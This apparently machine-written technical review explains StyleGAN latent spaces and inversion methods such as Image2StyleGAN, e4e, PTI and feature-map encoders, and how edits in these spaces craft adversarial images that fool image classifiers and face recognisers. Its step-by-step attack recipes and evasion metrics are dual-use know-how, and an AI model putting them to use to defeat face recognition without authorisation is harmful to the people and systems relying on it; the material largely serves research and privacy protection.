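# StyleGAN inversion and style-space edits as adversarial attacks on real images

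## StyleGAN, its latent spaces and adversarial examples

StyleGAN is a family of neural networks that generate images, best known for photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist. It builds each image from a short vector of numbers called the latent code. Many real photographs have a code from which StyleGAN produces a similar picture, and small changes to that code alter the picture in ordinary-looking ways, such as lighter hair, a slightly wider mouth or softer lighting. Researchers use this to test other vision models. They start from a photograph that an image classifier or face recogniser handles correctly and search the neighbouring codes for a picture that the model gets wrong but a person still gets right. The same search is also a privacy tool for people who want to post portraits that automated face recognition will fail to match to them.

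Write x for the source photograph, G for the generator and f for the victim, the model that the attack aims to fool. The attack then runs in four steps:

1. Invert the photograph, i.e. find a code w0 for which the generator's output resembles x. An encoder network can predict the code, an optimiser can search for it, or one can adjust the generator's own weights to suit the photograph.
2. Check the reconstruction, x_rec = G(w0), against x. Any difference at this point is inversion error, and it exists before anyone has tried to fool anything.
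3. Perturb the code in small steps that push f towards a wrong answer, with a penalty for drifting too far from the photograph. The result is the attacked image, x_adv.
4. Show x_adv to the victim and see what it returns.

Le and Carlsson (2024), in *StyleAdv*, built a privacy tool for portraits along these lines. An encoder supplies w0, and gradient descent then changes the code so as to minimise

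L = λ_P · L_P + λ_SE · L_SE − λ_ID · L_ID

where L_P is the perceptual distance between the new image and the photograph, L_SE is the squared distance between the new code and the old one, and L_ID is how far apart a face recogniser places the two faces. The minus sign means that the optimiser gains by pushing the identities apart, and the λ weights set the price it pays in visible change. Every so often the program tests the current image on a victim model, and it stops once the victim's distance passes a set threshold.

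The second step is easy to skip, but skipping it can mislead. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced StyleGAN2 in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* and projected images back into the generator's latent space. Images that StyleGAN2 had generated came back almost perfectly, but real photographs came back with clear differences, even though they were from its training set. Because x_rec already differs from x, it is worth running f on x_rec before any edit. If the victim gets x_rec wrong, the error can't be credited to the adversarial search.

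### From random vector to image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In older designs, the generator receives a random vector at its first layer and computes the image from it. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, removed that input layer. Their StyleGAN starts every image from the same learned array of numbers, 4×4 pixels with 512 channels, and adds the information that makes one image differ from another at each layer.

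The random vector z has 512 entries drawn from a normal distribution. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers turns it into a second vector w, also with 512 entries. Because the distribution of z is fixed in advance, the probability of sampling each combination of features has to match how often that combination occurs in the training data. If the training set contains no long-haired men, for example, the map from z to images must curve to exclude that combination, which entangles hair length with sex. The distribution of w is not fixed, so training can partly disentangle such features.

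Each layer of the generator then applies its own learned affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) to w. The output is that layer's style: in StyleGAN2, one number per feature channel. A feature channel is a grid of activations, one of the several hundred stacked images that a layer passes to the next, and its style value scales it. StyleGAN2 does the scaling on the convolution weights instead of on the activations, which comes to the same thing. If v_ijk is the weight that connects input channel i to output channel j at kernel position k, and s_i is the style value of channel i, the modulated weight is

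v′_ijk = s_i · v_ijk

Left alone, a large style value would inflate everything downstream. So the layer divides by the size of the outgoing weights, a step called demodulation:

v″_ijk = v′_ijk / √( Σ_i,k (v′_ijk)² + ε )

with ε a tiny constant against division by zero. Karras and colleagues derived this on the assumption that the incoming activations are independent with unit standard deviation. It replaced an operation in the first StyleGAN that normalised each feature map by its own measured mean and variance, and which they blamed for droplet-shaped blemishes in the images.

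Multiplying all the style values of such a layer by the same factor changes nothing, apart from the effect of ε, because the division cancels the factor. The effect of a style edit therefore depends on how large a channel's value is relative to the other channels' values. For example, if two input channels have equal weights of 1 and styles (1, 1), their weights after demodulation are both about 0.71. Raising the first style to 2 changes these weights to about 0.89 and 0.45, so the edit strengthens the first channel and also weakens the second, whose style did not change.

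The image grows from 4×4 to 1024×1024 pixels, doubling at each stage. At every resolution, a small extra convolution called tRGB converts the current feature maps to red, green and blue, and the generator adds these outputs together to form the final image. The tRGB convolutions have their own style values.

Each layer also receives a single-channel image of random noise, which it scales and adds to its feature maps. In the 2018 experiments, changing the noise moved individual hairs and altered stubble, skin pores and bits of background, but pose and identity did not change. Noise acts pixel by pixel, whereas styles scale whole feature maps and so control the image globally.

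A style controls different features depending on which layer it feeds. Karras and colleagues copied subsets of styles from one generated face to another. Styles for the 4×4 and 8×8 layers carried over pose, face shape, general hair style and glasses. Those for the 16×16 and 32×32 layers carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Those for layers from 64×64 upwards carried over mostly the colour scheme and fine texture. An attacker who perturbs only the late-layer styles therefore mostly changes the face's colour and texture, while perturbing the early-layer styles mostly changes its pose and shape.

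### The latent spaces and their sizes

An attacker can intervene at several points along this path, and each point defines a space of possible codes. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) counts the dimensions of three of these spaces, W, W+ and S, for a StyleGAN2 that produces 1024-pixel images. Z has 512 dimensions, one for each entry of the random vector. The size of F depends on where one cuts into the generator. The table gives its size for a cut at 32×32 pixels, where *StyleSpace Analysis* lists 512 channels.

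| Space | What one point in it is | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input vector | 512 |
| W | one intermediate code, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate intermediate code for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S (style space) | all the channel-wise style values | 9,088 |
| F (feature space) | an intermediate feature map, plus styles for the later layers | 524,288 for a 32×32 map, plus the styles |

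S has 9,088 style values, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 belong to the tRGB convolutions, which set colour output. Wu and colleagues perturbed the tRGB values at random and found that this changed only colour, not shape.

The finished image has 1024 × 1024 × 3, or about 3.1 million, pixel values, while a code in W has only 512 numbers, one for every 6,144 pixel values. Most photographs can't be encoded accurately in so few numbers. W+ relaxes this limit by letting each layer use a different code, whereas all layers share the same code when the generator samples an image in the normal way.

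S is less constrained than W+, although it has slightly fewer dimensions. In W+, a single 512-number code determines the styles of both a convolution and the tRGB step at the same resolution. Together these can have up to 1,024 values, so most combinations can't be produced. In the last layers, 512 numbers determine only 64 style values, so the number of coordinates in W+ overstates the range of styles it can produce. In S, each value can be changed independently, and single values tend to control single attributes.

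F is a different kind of space because a feature map has a value at each position, so it can represent a hand, an earring or an odd shadow at one particular place. A style value multiplies an entire channel and cannot scale the left half of the picture differently from the right.

*Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models*, a survey by Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2025), groups Z, W, W+ and S as style spaces and lists the feature space separately. It also includes the parameter space, the generator's weights, which generator tuning changes for a single image.

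A latent space with more freedom reproduces a photograph more closely but is usually harder to edit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection*, rank W as the most editable space but the one that reproduces the fewest photographs, F as the best at reconstruction but the least editable, and W+ as between the two. In their experiments, F gave the best image quality together with strong attack success, even though an adversarial perturbation is itself an edit. W+, the usual choice for face privacy, did worse than both W and F.

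### Adversarial examples and the pixel bound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. Two groups found in 2013 that gradient methods produce such inputs efficiently, and for years nearly all work kept the alteration tiny. The usual formulation asks for an image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The norm measures the size of the change in pixel values. It is the largest change to any single value when p = ∞, the Euclidean length of the whole change when p = 2, and the number of values altered when p = 0. If ε is small enough, nobody needs to check that the picture still shows a cat.

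Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the bound. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image with f(x) ≠ o(x), where o(x) is the label that people would give, so bounded examples are a special case. They searched a GAN's latent space for handwritten digits that a classifier misread. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed not to be fooled on more than 5.8% of the training images by any perturbation with ε = 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues made 1,000 misread images for each digit. Without a bound, people have to check what the images show, so five raters voted on each one, and they put 88.8% of the images in the intended class. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only bounded perturbations.

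A larger bound would allow noise as well as meaningful edits. Lightening brown hair by 60 levels on the 0–255 scale leaves the person clearly recognizable, but an ε of 0.1 forbids this edit because it allows changes of only about 25 levels. Raising the limit to 60 levels would allow the edit, but also 60 levels of static over the entire face. The norm measures how much pixels change, but not whether they change together. The problem is worse for lighting changes because they affect nearly every pixel.

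Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, fooled classifiers by shifting the hue and saturation of a whole image by constant amounts while keeping each pixel's brightness value. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image. The accuracy of a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network trained to resist bounded perturbations fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so that training gave little protection against colour shifts. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but the defender already knew which transformation to expect. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) extended the idea to adaptive recolouring and borrowed textures, again producing natural-looking images far from the originals in pixel distance.

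Li and colleagues point out that even noise within the pixel-norm bound tends to leave conspicuous artefacts on faces. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) also treats pixel norms as a poor measure of perceptual similarity. It lists latent-space search as one of several alternatives, alongside geometric changes, recolouring and style transfer.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing such images on people, gives a stricter definition. It starts from a source image that the model f classifies correctly. People must give the altered version the same label as the source, while f must give it a different one. People's average rating of how modified the image looks must also differ from their rating of unaltered images by at most a tolerance Δ, which the researchers set at 0.2 in their own study. An attack that limits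 movement in latent space can still qualify, because that limit does not restrict the pixels.

None of these three conditions requires x_adv to look like x. If the victim model classifies faces as smiling or not, for example, an attack could satisfy all three by replacing the person in x with a different, equally natural, smiling person. Preserving the source image is a separate problem, and for StyleGAN attacks it is the harder one, because inversion changes the image before the attack begins.

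### What the attacker knows about the victim

The attacker owns the generator and can compute anything about it, so the threat setting concerns only the attacker's knowledge of the victim model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, with full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, with little or none. Grey-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

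In the white-box setting the attacker can differentiate straight through both networks. If L is a loss that falls as f's answer gets worse, the chain rule gives

∇_w L(f(G(w))) = J_G(w)ᵀ · ∇_x L(f(x)), evaluated at x = G(w)

Here J_G is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent number. The attacker steps against this gradient to lower L. The right-hand factor, with its sign reversed, is the direction in pixel space that lowers L fastest, and it generally looks like noise. Multiplying by J_Gᵀ keeps only the changes that the generator can make by changing its latent code. An attacker can also differentiate with respect to style values instead. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, ranked the dimensions of S in this way and shifted one at a time until the classifier's score for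 the true class fell to 0.50, though they used generated digits rather than inverted photographs.

A black-box attacker who can query the victim model has less information. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change when the input changes slightly. If it returns only labels, the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

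Transfer attacks need no queries to the victim model. The attacker makes x_adv against a surrogate, a model whose gradients are available, and the victim often makes the same error, apparently because models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries. To avoid overfitting x_adv to a single surrogate, Li and colleagues average the loss over several face recognisers and randomly resize the image or add noise to it before each evaluation.

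In practice, attacks can combine these settings. Le and Carlsson take gradients from a surrogate and query the victim perhaps one to three times, only to decide when to stop. The resulting success rate is not quite a pure transfer result, since the victim's responses partly determine how far the edit goes.

### Labels, distances and thresholds

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The attack succeeds when it changes the predicted class. It is untargeted if any wrong class counts as success and targeted if the attacker has chosen a specific one.

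A face recogniser maps each face to a vector, called an embedding, rather than to one of a fixed list of classes. It is trained to place photographs of the same person close together. In verification, the system computes the distance D between the embeddings of two photographs, often as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. If D is at most a threshold τ, it classifies them as the same person. In identification, it compares one photograph with a gallery of known people and returns the nearest match or the r nearest.

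Dodging means making the system miss the true person, which under verification requires pushing x_adv further than τ from other photographs of the sitter. Impersonation means bringing x_adv within τ of a chosen other person. Impersonation can succeed while dodging fails, because an image can lie within τ of both people at once. Privacy tools use either approach. Li and colleagues pull the protected portrait towards a target identity, whereas the StyleAdv loss given earlier only pushes it away from the sitter, although the tool also has a targeted mode.

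Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold τ. A low τ gives a low false acceptance rate but rejects more genuine matches. It also makes dodging easier, because the attacker has a shorter distance to clear, and impersonation harder, because the attacker has to get closer to the target. Success rates against face recognisers therefore mean little without the false acceptance rate at which the experimenters set τ. Li and colleagues ran one comparison at three rates, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In identification, the length r of the list has a similar effect, and a longer list makes dodging harder.

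### Attack success rate, LPIPS and FID

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the victim model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wanted. A higher rate means a stronger attack. The denominator should include only images that the model handled correctly before the attack; otherwise the rate could count mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images look. It runs both through a trained vision network and adds up the weighted squared differences between their activations at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A lower score means the images are more similar. For an inverted photograph, the choice of images to compare matters a good deal. LPIPS between the reconstruction x_rec and the adversarial image x_adv measures the adversarial edit alone,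 so it can be very small even if the inversion lost the sitter's glasses. Comparing the original photograph x with x_adv also includes the inversion error, and so measures the total change to the photograph.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of images. It passes each set through an Inception network, a standard image classifier, summarises the resulting features by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

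FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

A lower FID again means a closer match. On a set of 70,000 high-quality portraits, the original StyleGAN scored 4.40 and StyleGAN2 scored 2.84. FID does not compare each attacked image with its source, so a method that turned each sitter into a different plausible person could still score well. Karras and colleagues add that the classifier underlying FID relies more on texture than on shape, and they show generators with identical FID but plainly different image quality.

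Human ratings are still a better and stricter test of whether an edit is visible than the metrics are. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 participants rate real photographs and photographs altered by six unrestricted attacks. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. All six failed the test of imperceptibility. None used StyleGAN, so the result doesn't show how StyleGAN edits would fare, but it is a reason to distrust claims of invisibility that rest on LPIPS or FID alone.

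## Three ways to invert a real image: encoders, optimisation and generator tuning

Optimisation inverts each photograph with a separate search for a suitable code, which takes minutes. An encoder, trained once on many images, inverts a new photograph in a few hundredths of a second. Generator tuning holds a roughly suitable code fixed and changes the generator's weights until that code produces the photograph.

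An attack needs inversion to produce a code that reconstructs the image faithfully and also responds well to small changes, since the attack consists of such changes. Early methods mostly improved one of these by worsening the other, and much of the later research tries to avoid that trade-off.

### Optimisation: a new search for every photograph

Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, gave the procedure that most later work builds on. It needs an aligned photograph x, a frozen generator and a starting code. At each step the program generates an image from the current code, measures how far it is from x, and moves the code a little way down the gradient of that distance. It stops when the distance stops shrinking. The distance is

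L(w) = Σ_j (1/N_j) · ‖φ_j(G(w)) − φ_j(x)‖² + (1/N) · ‖G(w) − x‖²

The last term is the mean squared difference between the N pixel values. The sum before it is a perceptual loss, where φ_j denotes the activations at one of four layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and N_j is the number of those activations. Abdal and colleagues needed both parts because the pixel term alone did not lead to good codes.

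For faces, the average code of W was the best starting point, giving a final loss about 12% lower than a random start. For dogs and cars, a random start did slightly better.

Abdal and colleagues tried the method on 25 images of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings, using a generator trained only on human faces. Searching in W did not give reasonable results. Searching in W+ reproduced the faces well, apart from some smoothing and a few lost details, and produced passable cats, dogs, paintings and cars. The codes for cars lay about 83 units from the average face's code, compared with 31 for faces. When they blended the codes of two non-face images from different classes, the contours of human faces appeared in the images in between. They guess that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later layers cover it.

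In another test they erased parts of a portrait before inverting it. When they erased the nose, inversion reproduced the eyes and mouth much as before, but the generator did not fill in the nose. Staying inside W+ therefore does not by itself keep a picture face-like, so an attack that searches W+ needs another constraint, such as StyleAdv's penalty on drift in the latent code.

The method is also sensitive to the face's position. When a face was shifted 140 or 160 pixels sideways, the inversion could fail to produce a valid face, and rotated or rescaled faces came out blurred. The standard pipeline therefore moves each face to a fixed position before inverting it.

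The generator's noise images can also store detail. Image2StyleGAN++, the 2020 successor to Image2StyleGAN, optimises them along with the W+ code to restore fine texture, as the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes. The procedure that Karras and colleagues published with StyleGAN2 also optimises noise, but it adds a penalty that keeps recognisable content out of it. This is sensible if the picture will be edited afterwards, because noise acts at fixed pixel positions and a mole stored there would not move with the face when the head turned.

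In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) timed such searches on an Nvidia RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card. A 450-step search in W took about a minute, and a 2,100-step search in W+ took four and a half minutes.

Optimisation in W+ typically fails by overfitting. The loss doesn't reward codes that can be edited later, so the search may end at an arbitrary point that happens to reproduce x. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, show a nearly perfect reconstruction of this kind that goes wrong when they try to change the person's age. When they inverted a photograph with a patch pasted into it, the optimiser copied the clumsy composite closely, whereas their encoder returned a less exact but more realistic picture.

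### Encoders: one pass through a trained network

The easiest way to train an encoder E is on the generator's own output. One samples a code w, generates G(w), and trains E to recover the code by minimising ‖w − E(G(w))‖. In *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue that such an encoder tends to reconstruct real photographs poorly because it never sees any in training. The loss also doesn't measure how errors in the code change the generated image. They instead feed E real photographs, pass its code through the frozen generator, and compare the resulting image with the photograph by pixels and VGG features. They also train a discriminator alongside E to penalise reconstructions that look unreal.

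pSp (short for pixel2style2pixel), which Richardson, Alaluf and colleagues introduced in 2020, was the first encoder for W+. It extracts features from the photograph at several resolutions and predicts a separate code for each generator layer. Its training loss combines squared pixel error, LPIPS and an identity term like StyleAdv's L_ID, which pSp minimises instead of maximising. The identity term works only for faces. Tov and colleagues later replaced it, for cars and animals, with the similarity of features from a general-purpose image network.

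ReStyle (Alaluf, Patashnik and Cohen-Or, 2021) refines the encoder's output over several passes. In each pass, the encoder takes the photograph and the current reconstruction and predicts a correction to the latent code, which the generator uses to make a new reconstruction. This resembles optimisation with learned steps instead of gradient steps, and a handful of passes can achieve some of the improvement that would otherwise take hundreds of gradient steps.

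Encoders do worst on photographs unlike their training data. *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning* (2026) inverts portraits of patients with severe facial asymmetry. Its encoder, trained mostly on healthy faces, reconstructed these portraits poorly in one pass, so the method refined the encoder's code with 30 gradient steps, giving extra weight to errors around the eyes and mouth. Such hybrids are common because a good starting code removes the need for most of the optimisation.

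Whether slow optimisation is practical depends on how the image will be used. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) uses a modified pSp encoder for incoming faces, which need a real-time response, and optimisation for reference images, whose codes it can store and reuse. An attacker with one valuable photograph can also use optimisation, but someone protecting every portrait uploaded to a website needs the speed of an encoder.

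### Why W+ reconstructs better and edits worse

W+ gives each layer its own code and allows codes that the mapping network would never output. This lets it reproduce an unusual photograph, but the generator was not trained to make good images from such codes, and directions that turn a head or add a smile may not have their usual effect on them. When Tov and colleagues inverted a car into W+ and then edited it, the car's body warped, while the same edits worked well on a visually similar image from W.

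They call this the distortion–editability trade-off, where distortion means inversion error. Roich and colleagues measured editability by applying the same head-turning edit to inverted portraits. The edit turned heads by 15 degrees when the codes lay in W but only about 11 degrees when they lay in W+.

e4e, the encoder that Tov and colleagues built, tries to use a little of W+ without straying far from W. It outputs one base code and 17 offsets for a 1024-pixel generator:

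E(x) = (w, w + Δ₁, …, w + Δ₁₇)

Two parts of its training keep the result close to W. A penalty on the sum of the offsets' lengths, Σ ‖Δ_i‖, discourages the layers from receiving different codes. But all 18 codes could be nearly identical and still be very different from the mapping network's output, so a second small network, a latent discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's codes from the mapping network's, and the encoder trains to make them indistinguishable. Training also starts with only the base code for the first 20,000 steps, then adds one offset every 2,000 steps, beginning with the layers that control coarse structure.

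Tov and colleagues compared e4e with the same encoder without these restraints, which for faces amounts to pSp. The average distance between an image's layer codes and their mean was 325 for the unrestrained encoder and 20 for e4e. They also generated images from known codes in W and encoded them again. The new codes were on average 365 units from the originals with the unrestrained encoder and 58 with e4e.

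This restraint made reconstructions less accurate. On faces, LPIPS rose from 0.17 to 0.23 and squared error from 0.03 to 0.05. But the edits looked better to people. In a study, 87 respondents chose the more realistic of two images. They preferred e4e in 86% of choices between edited faces and 56% of choices between unedited reconstructions of faces, so the restraint mattered much more after editing.

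On edited faces, FID was instead better for the unrestrained encoder, at 62 against 81 for e4e (lower is better). Tov and colleagues think that distortion affects the score. They give the example of an inversion method that reproduces every face perfectly but adds a realistic beard to each man. Every image would look real, but FID would rise because the set as a whole would differ from the source photographs. In an evaluation of attacks, FID can therefore penalise inversion error even where nothing looks artificial.

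The trade-off between likeness and editability is continuous. Tov and colleagues interpolated between the pSp and e4e codes of one photograph, and as the code moved towards W, the likeness gradually weakened and the edits became more convincing. An attacker could use the same interpolation to choose a balance between the two.

Zhu and colleagues put a similar restraint inside the optimiser. Starting from their encoder's prediction, they look for

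w0 = argmin_w ‖x − G(w)‖ + λ_vgg · ‖φ(x) − φ(G(w))‖ + λ_dom · ‖w − E(G(w))‖

The last term encodes the image that the current code produces and measures how far the result is from that code. Because the encoder tends to return codes that fit what the generator has learned, the term penalises an unusual code that only happens to reproduce the photograph. The paper calls codes that avoid this problem "in-domain". Enlarging the space of codes involved the same trade-off, since reconstruction became more accurate but the codes matched the generator's learned attributes less well.

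Newer papers still report a trade-off between reconstruction and editability, at least in part. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) swaps attributes such as glasses between faces, using encoders for W, W+, S and F. The W+ encoders swapped attributes more cleanly than the others, but with slightly lower reconstruction quality. *LatRef-Diff* (2026), which edits faces with a diffusion model instead, says a weakness of GAN editing is that efforts to preserve facial detail often push the latent code away from the generator's true distribution.

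All this evidence concerns edits such as smiles, age and pose. An adversarial edit doesn't have to look like anything in particular, so it may succeed with a code that edits badly in the ordinary sense. Li and colleagues got good results in F, the space they ranked least editable, which suggests that the trade-off may not apply to attacks.

### Pivotal tuning: changing the generator to fit the photograph

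Roich and colleagues accept a poor likeness from an editable code and then repair the likeness by changing the generator. Write θ for the generator's original weights and θ* for the tuned ones. Their method, Pivotal Tuning Inversion (PTI), works like this:

1. Find a pivot. With θ frozen, optimise a code w0 in W and the noise images n for 450 steps, minimising LPIPS(x, G(w0, n; θ)) + λ_n · L_n(n). L_n is the penalty that keeps picture content out of the noise.
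2. Freeze the pivot and unfreeze the weights. For 350 steps, adjust the weights so that the same code gives a closer match, using the loss L_pt = LPIPS(x, x_rec) + λ_L2 · L2(x, x_rec), where x_rec = G(w0; θ*) and L2 is the squared pixel error.
3. During the tuning, check a nearby code at every step. Draw a random vector, pass it through the mapping network to get w_z, and move from the pivot a fixed distance α towards it:

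w_r = w0 + α · (w_z − w0) / ‖w_z − w0‖

4. Generate an image from w_r with the old weights and another with the new ones, and add their difference to the loss. This locality regulariser is L_R = LPIPS(G(w_r; θ), G(w_r; θ*)) + λ_R,L2 · L2(G(w_r; θ), G(w_r; θ*)), and the tuning as a whole minimises L_pt + λ_R · L_R.

Roich and colleagues set α to 30, λ_R to 0.1 and the weights on squared error to 1. Because α is fixed, every point the regulariser checks lies on a sphere of radius 30 around the pivot. In effect, the regulariser favours a generator that produces the sitter at the pivot and the same people as before tuning at that distance.

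Without the regulariser, tuning degrades images generated from other parts of the latent space. Roich and colleagues call this a ripple effect, and it was strongest when they tuned one generator to 12 people at once. Random latent codes produced faces with artefacts or altered identities. With the regulariser, they produced almost the same faces as in the original generator, and the tuned generator still reconstructed the 12 target portraits about as well as without it.

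The choice of pivot mattered a great deal. Starting from the average code or a random code left much more distortion, even after tuning. Starting from a W+ code gave weaker edits, so tuning could not make up for a poorly chosen pivot. The code hardly changed when it was optimised along with the weights, so the method can keep it fixed.

On 1,000 test portraits, PTI reached an LPIPS of 0.09, against 0.34 for optimisation in W+ and 0.40 for optimisation in W. It recovered hands and face paint that the other methods lost. The head-turning edit turned PTI's portraits by 14.9 degrees, almost as far as in W. After single edits, identity similarity, measured with a face recogniser, averaged 0.90 for PTI, 0.85 for W+ and 0.82 for W. But the edits changed the W+ portraits less, which helped their similarity scores. When every method had to turn the head by the same ten degrees, PTI led W+ by only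 0.78 to 0.77.

The whole process took less than three minutes on the RTX 2080. It also produces a separate set of about 30 million weights for each photograph. Photographs of several people can share one tuned generator, but the tuning time then grows with the number of people. An attacker can also perturb the weights, by tuning them until a classifier makes an error.

HyperStyle (Alaluf, Tov and colleagues, 2022) replaces PTI's tuning loop with a prediction. An encoder supplies a code in W and the generator makes a first reconstruction. A hypernetwork, i.e. a network that outputs changes to another network's weights, takes the photograph and this reconstruction and predicts how the generator should differ. Predicting a separate change for each of the generator's weights would require an enormous output, so HyperStyle predicts one number Δ_ij for each pair of input channel i and output channel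 j. With v_ijk for a convolution weight, as before, the new weight is

v̂_ijk = v_ijk · (1 + Δ_ij)

The weights at all positions in a kernel thus grow or shrink together. As in ReStyle, the network repeats the prediction a few times, using the latest reconstruction each time. This fits the generator to one photograph in a fraction of a second, with no gradient steps. Like an encoder, however, it can stop before the reconstruction matches the photograph well. The encoder that failed on asymmetrical patients was based on HyperStyle.

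### Feature maps recover the lost detail

*StyleRes* (Pehlivan, Dalva and Dundar, 2023) describes the same trade-off between low-rate codes, which lose detail, and high-rate codes, which keep it but give worse edits. Most of the progress in encoders since 2022 has come from using both. The encoder predicts a low-rate W+ code and a high-rate feature map, which replaces or supplements the output of one of the generator's middle layers.

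The first feed-forward encoder to do this, in 2022, was Feature-Style, the subject of *A Style-Based GAN Encoder for High Fidelity*. For a 1024-pixel face it predicts a feature map F of 16×16 positions and 512 channels. When someone edits the code from w to w̃, the map has to change as well, and Feature-Style uses simple addition:

F̃ = F + G_K(w̃) − G_K(w)

Here G_K is the output of the generator's first K layers. If we write F as G_K(w) + r, where r is the detail that the code alone could not supply, the formula gives F̃ = G_K(w̃) + r. The edit changes the face but leaves r where it was, so if the head turns, an earring stored in r will no longer be attached to the ear.

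In *Edit-discrepancy-guided feature transformation in encoder-based GAN inversion for real image attribute editing*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested additive editing in their system and found that it caused ghosting. Replacing addition with a trained editor raised the identity similarity of turned heads from 0.73 to 0.84.

StyleFeatureEditor (Bobkov, Titov and colleagues, 2024) also uses a trained editor. It first trains an encoder to extract the feature map, then trains a second network to adapt the map to a given edit. Its reconstruction error was a fraction of that of earlier encoders.

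*MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) does both jobs in one stage, with about a quarter as many parameters. Its state-space layers process patches of the image as a sequence, and the computation they need grows only linearly with the sequence's length. A module called the Fuser takes the photograph's features and an edit direction d, and outputs the feature map for the edited picture. With d = 0, it reconstructs the photograph. Removing the Fuser and passing the encoder's features straight to the generator raised LPIPS from 0.025 to 0.072.

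MambaStyle trains only on generated images, in pairs of a random face and the same face after an edit. This is in tension with the objection that encoders need to train on real photographs to reconstruct them well. But that objection was about encoders trained to match latent codes, whereas MambaStyle trains to match images and has a feature map to hold the detail, so the synthetic data may not have been the main problem.

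The table shows Lopez and colleagues' figures for portraits from the CelebA-HQ test set. L2 is the squared pixel error. Lower is better in every numeric column.

| Method | What it fits to the photograph | LPIPS | L2 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4e | W+ code, close to W | 0.199 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| pSp | W+ code | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| ReStyle | W+ code, in several passes | 0.130 | 0.028 | 0.138 |
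| HyperStyle | W code and predicted weight changes | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.275 |
| PTI | W code, then tuned weights | 0.085 | 0.008 | 124 |
| Feature-Style | W+ code and feature map | 0.067 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| StyleFeatureEditor | W+ code and feature map | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.070 |
| MambaStyle | W+ code and feature map | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.023 |

The figures for the older methods match those in the 2024 StyleFeatureEditor paper, so MambaStyle's time may come from a different machine, and its small lead in speed should not count for much. The large differences are reliable. Yan and colleagues reran several of these encoders on a single RTX 3090 and got 0.190 and 0.036 seconds for e4e and 0.020 and 0.078 seconds for StyleFeatureEditor.

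HyperStyle is about 450 times faster than PTI and comes close to its perceptual error, but PTI's pixel error is much lower. StyleFeatureEditor and MambaStyle beat PTI on both measures and take less than a tenth of a second. Encoders with feature maps therefore no longer sacrifice accuracy for speed. PTI and W+ optimisation, which some attack papers chose for fidelity, were reasonable choices by the standards of 2021.

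LPIPS scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same method on the same dataset. For e4e on CelebA-HQ, Roich and colleagues report 0.40, Tov and colleagues 0.23, and Lopez and colleagues 0.20, although all three report a squared error of about 0.05. An attack with an LPIPS of 0.2 may therefore be close to the source image or far from it, depending on how the researchers computed the score.

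Yan and colleagues' encoder has the lowest perceptual error in their comparison, an LPIPS of 0.016. It enlarges the feature map to 64×64 positions and keeps 512 channels. A cross-attention layer lets each position draw on the W+ code, and a stack of convolutions then restores fine detail. For edits, a separate module compares the generator's features before and after the change to work out where in the picture something should move. The method takes 0.121 seconds per edited image and has about 500 million parameters, more than any other encoder in the comparison.

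A map of that size holds about 2.1 million numbers, two-thirds as many as the finished image has pixel values. The reconstruction then relies more on the map copying the photograph than on the code describing it, so near-perfect results are not very surprising. Reconstructions with low error can still have visible faults. Yan and colleagues noticed a mesh-like texture on skin and hair in StyleFeatureEditor's reconstructions, despite its excellent scores.

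For attacks on face recognition, their most relevant measure is identity similarity, the cosine similarity between the recogniser's embeddings of each photograph and its reconstruction. It was 0.51 for e4e, 0.81 for Feature-Style, 0.95 for StyleFeatureEditor and 0.96 for their own encoder. Inversion with e4e therefore loses a good part of the person's identity before any attack starts.

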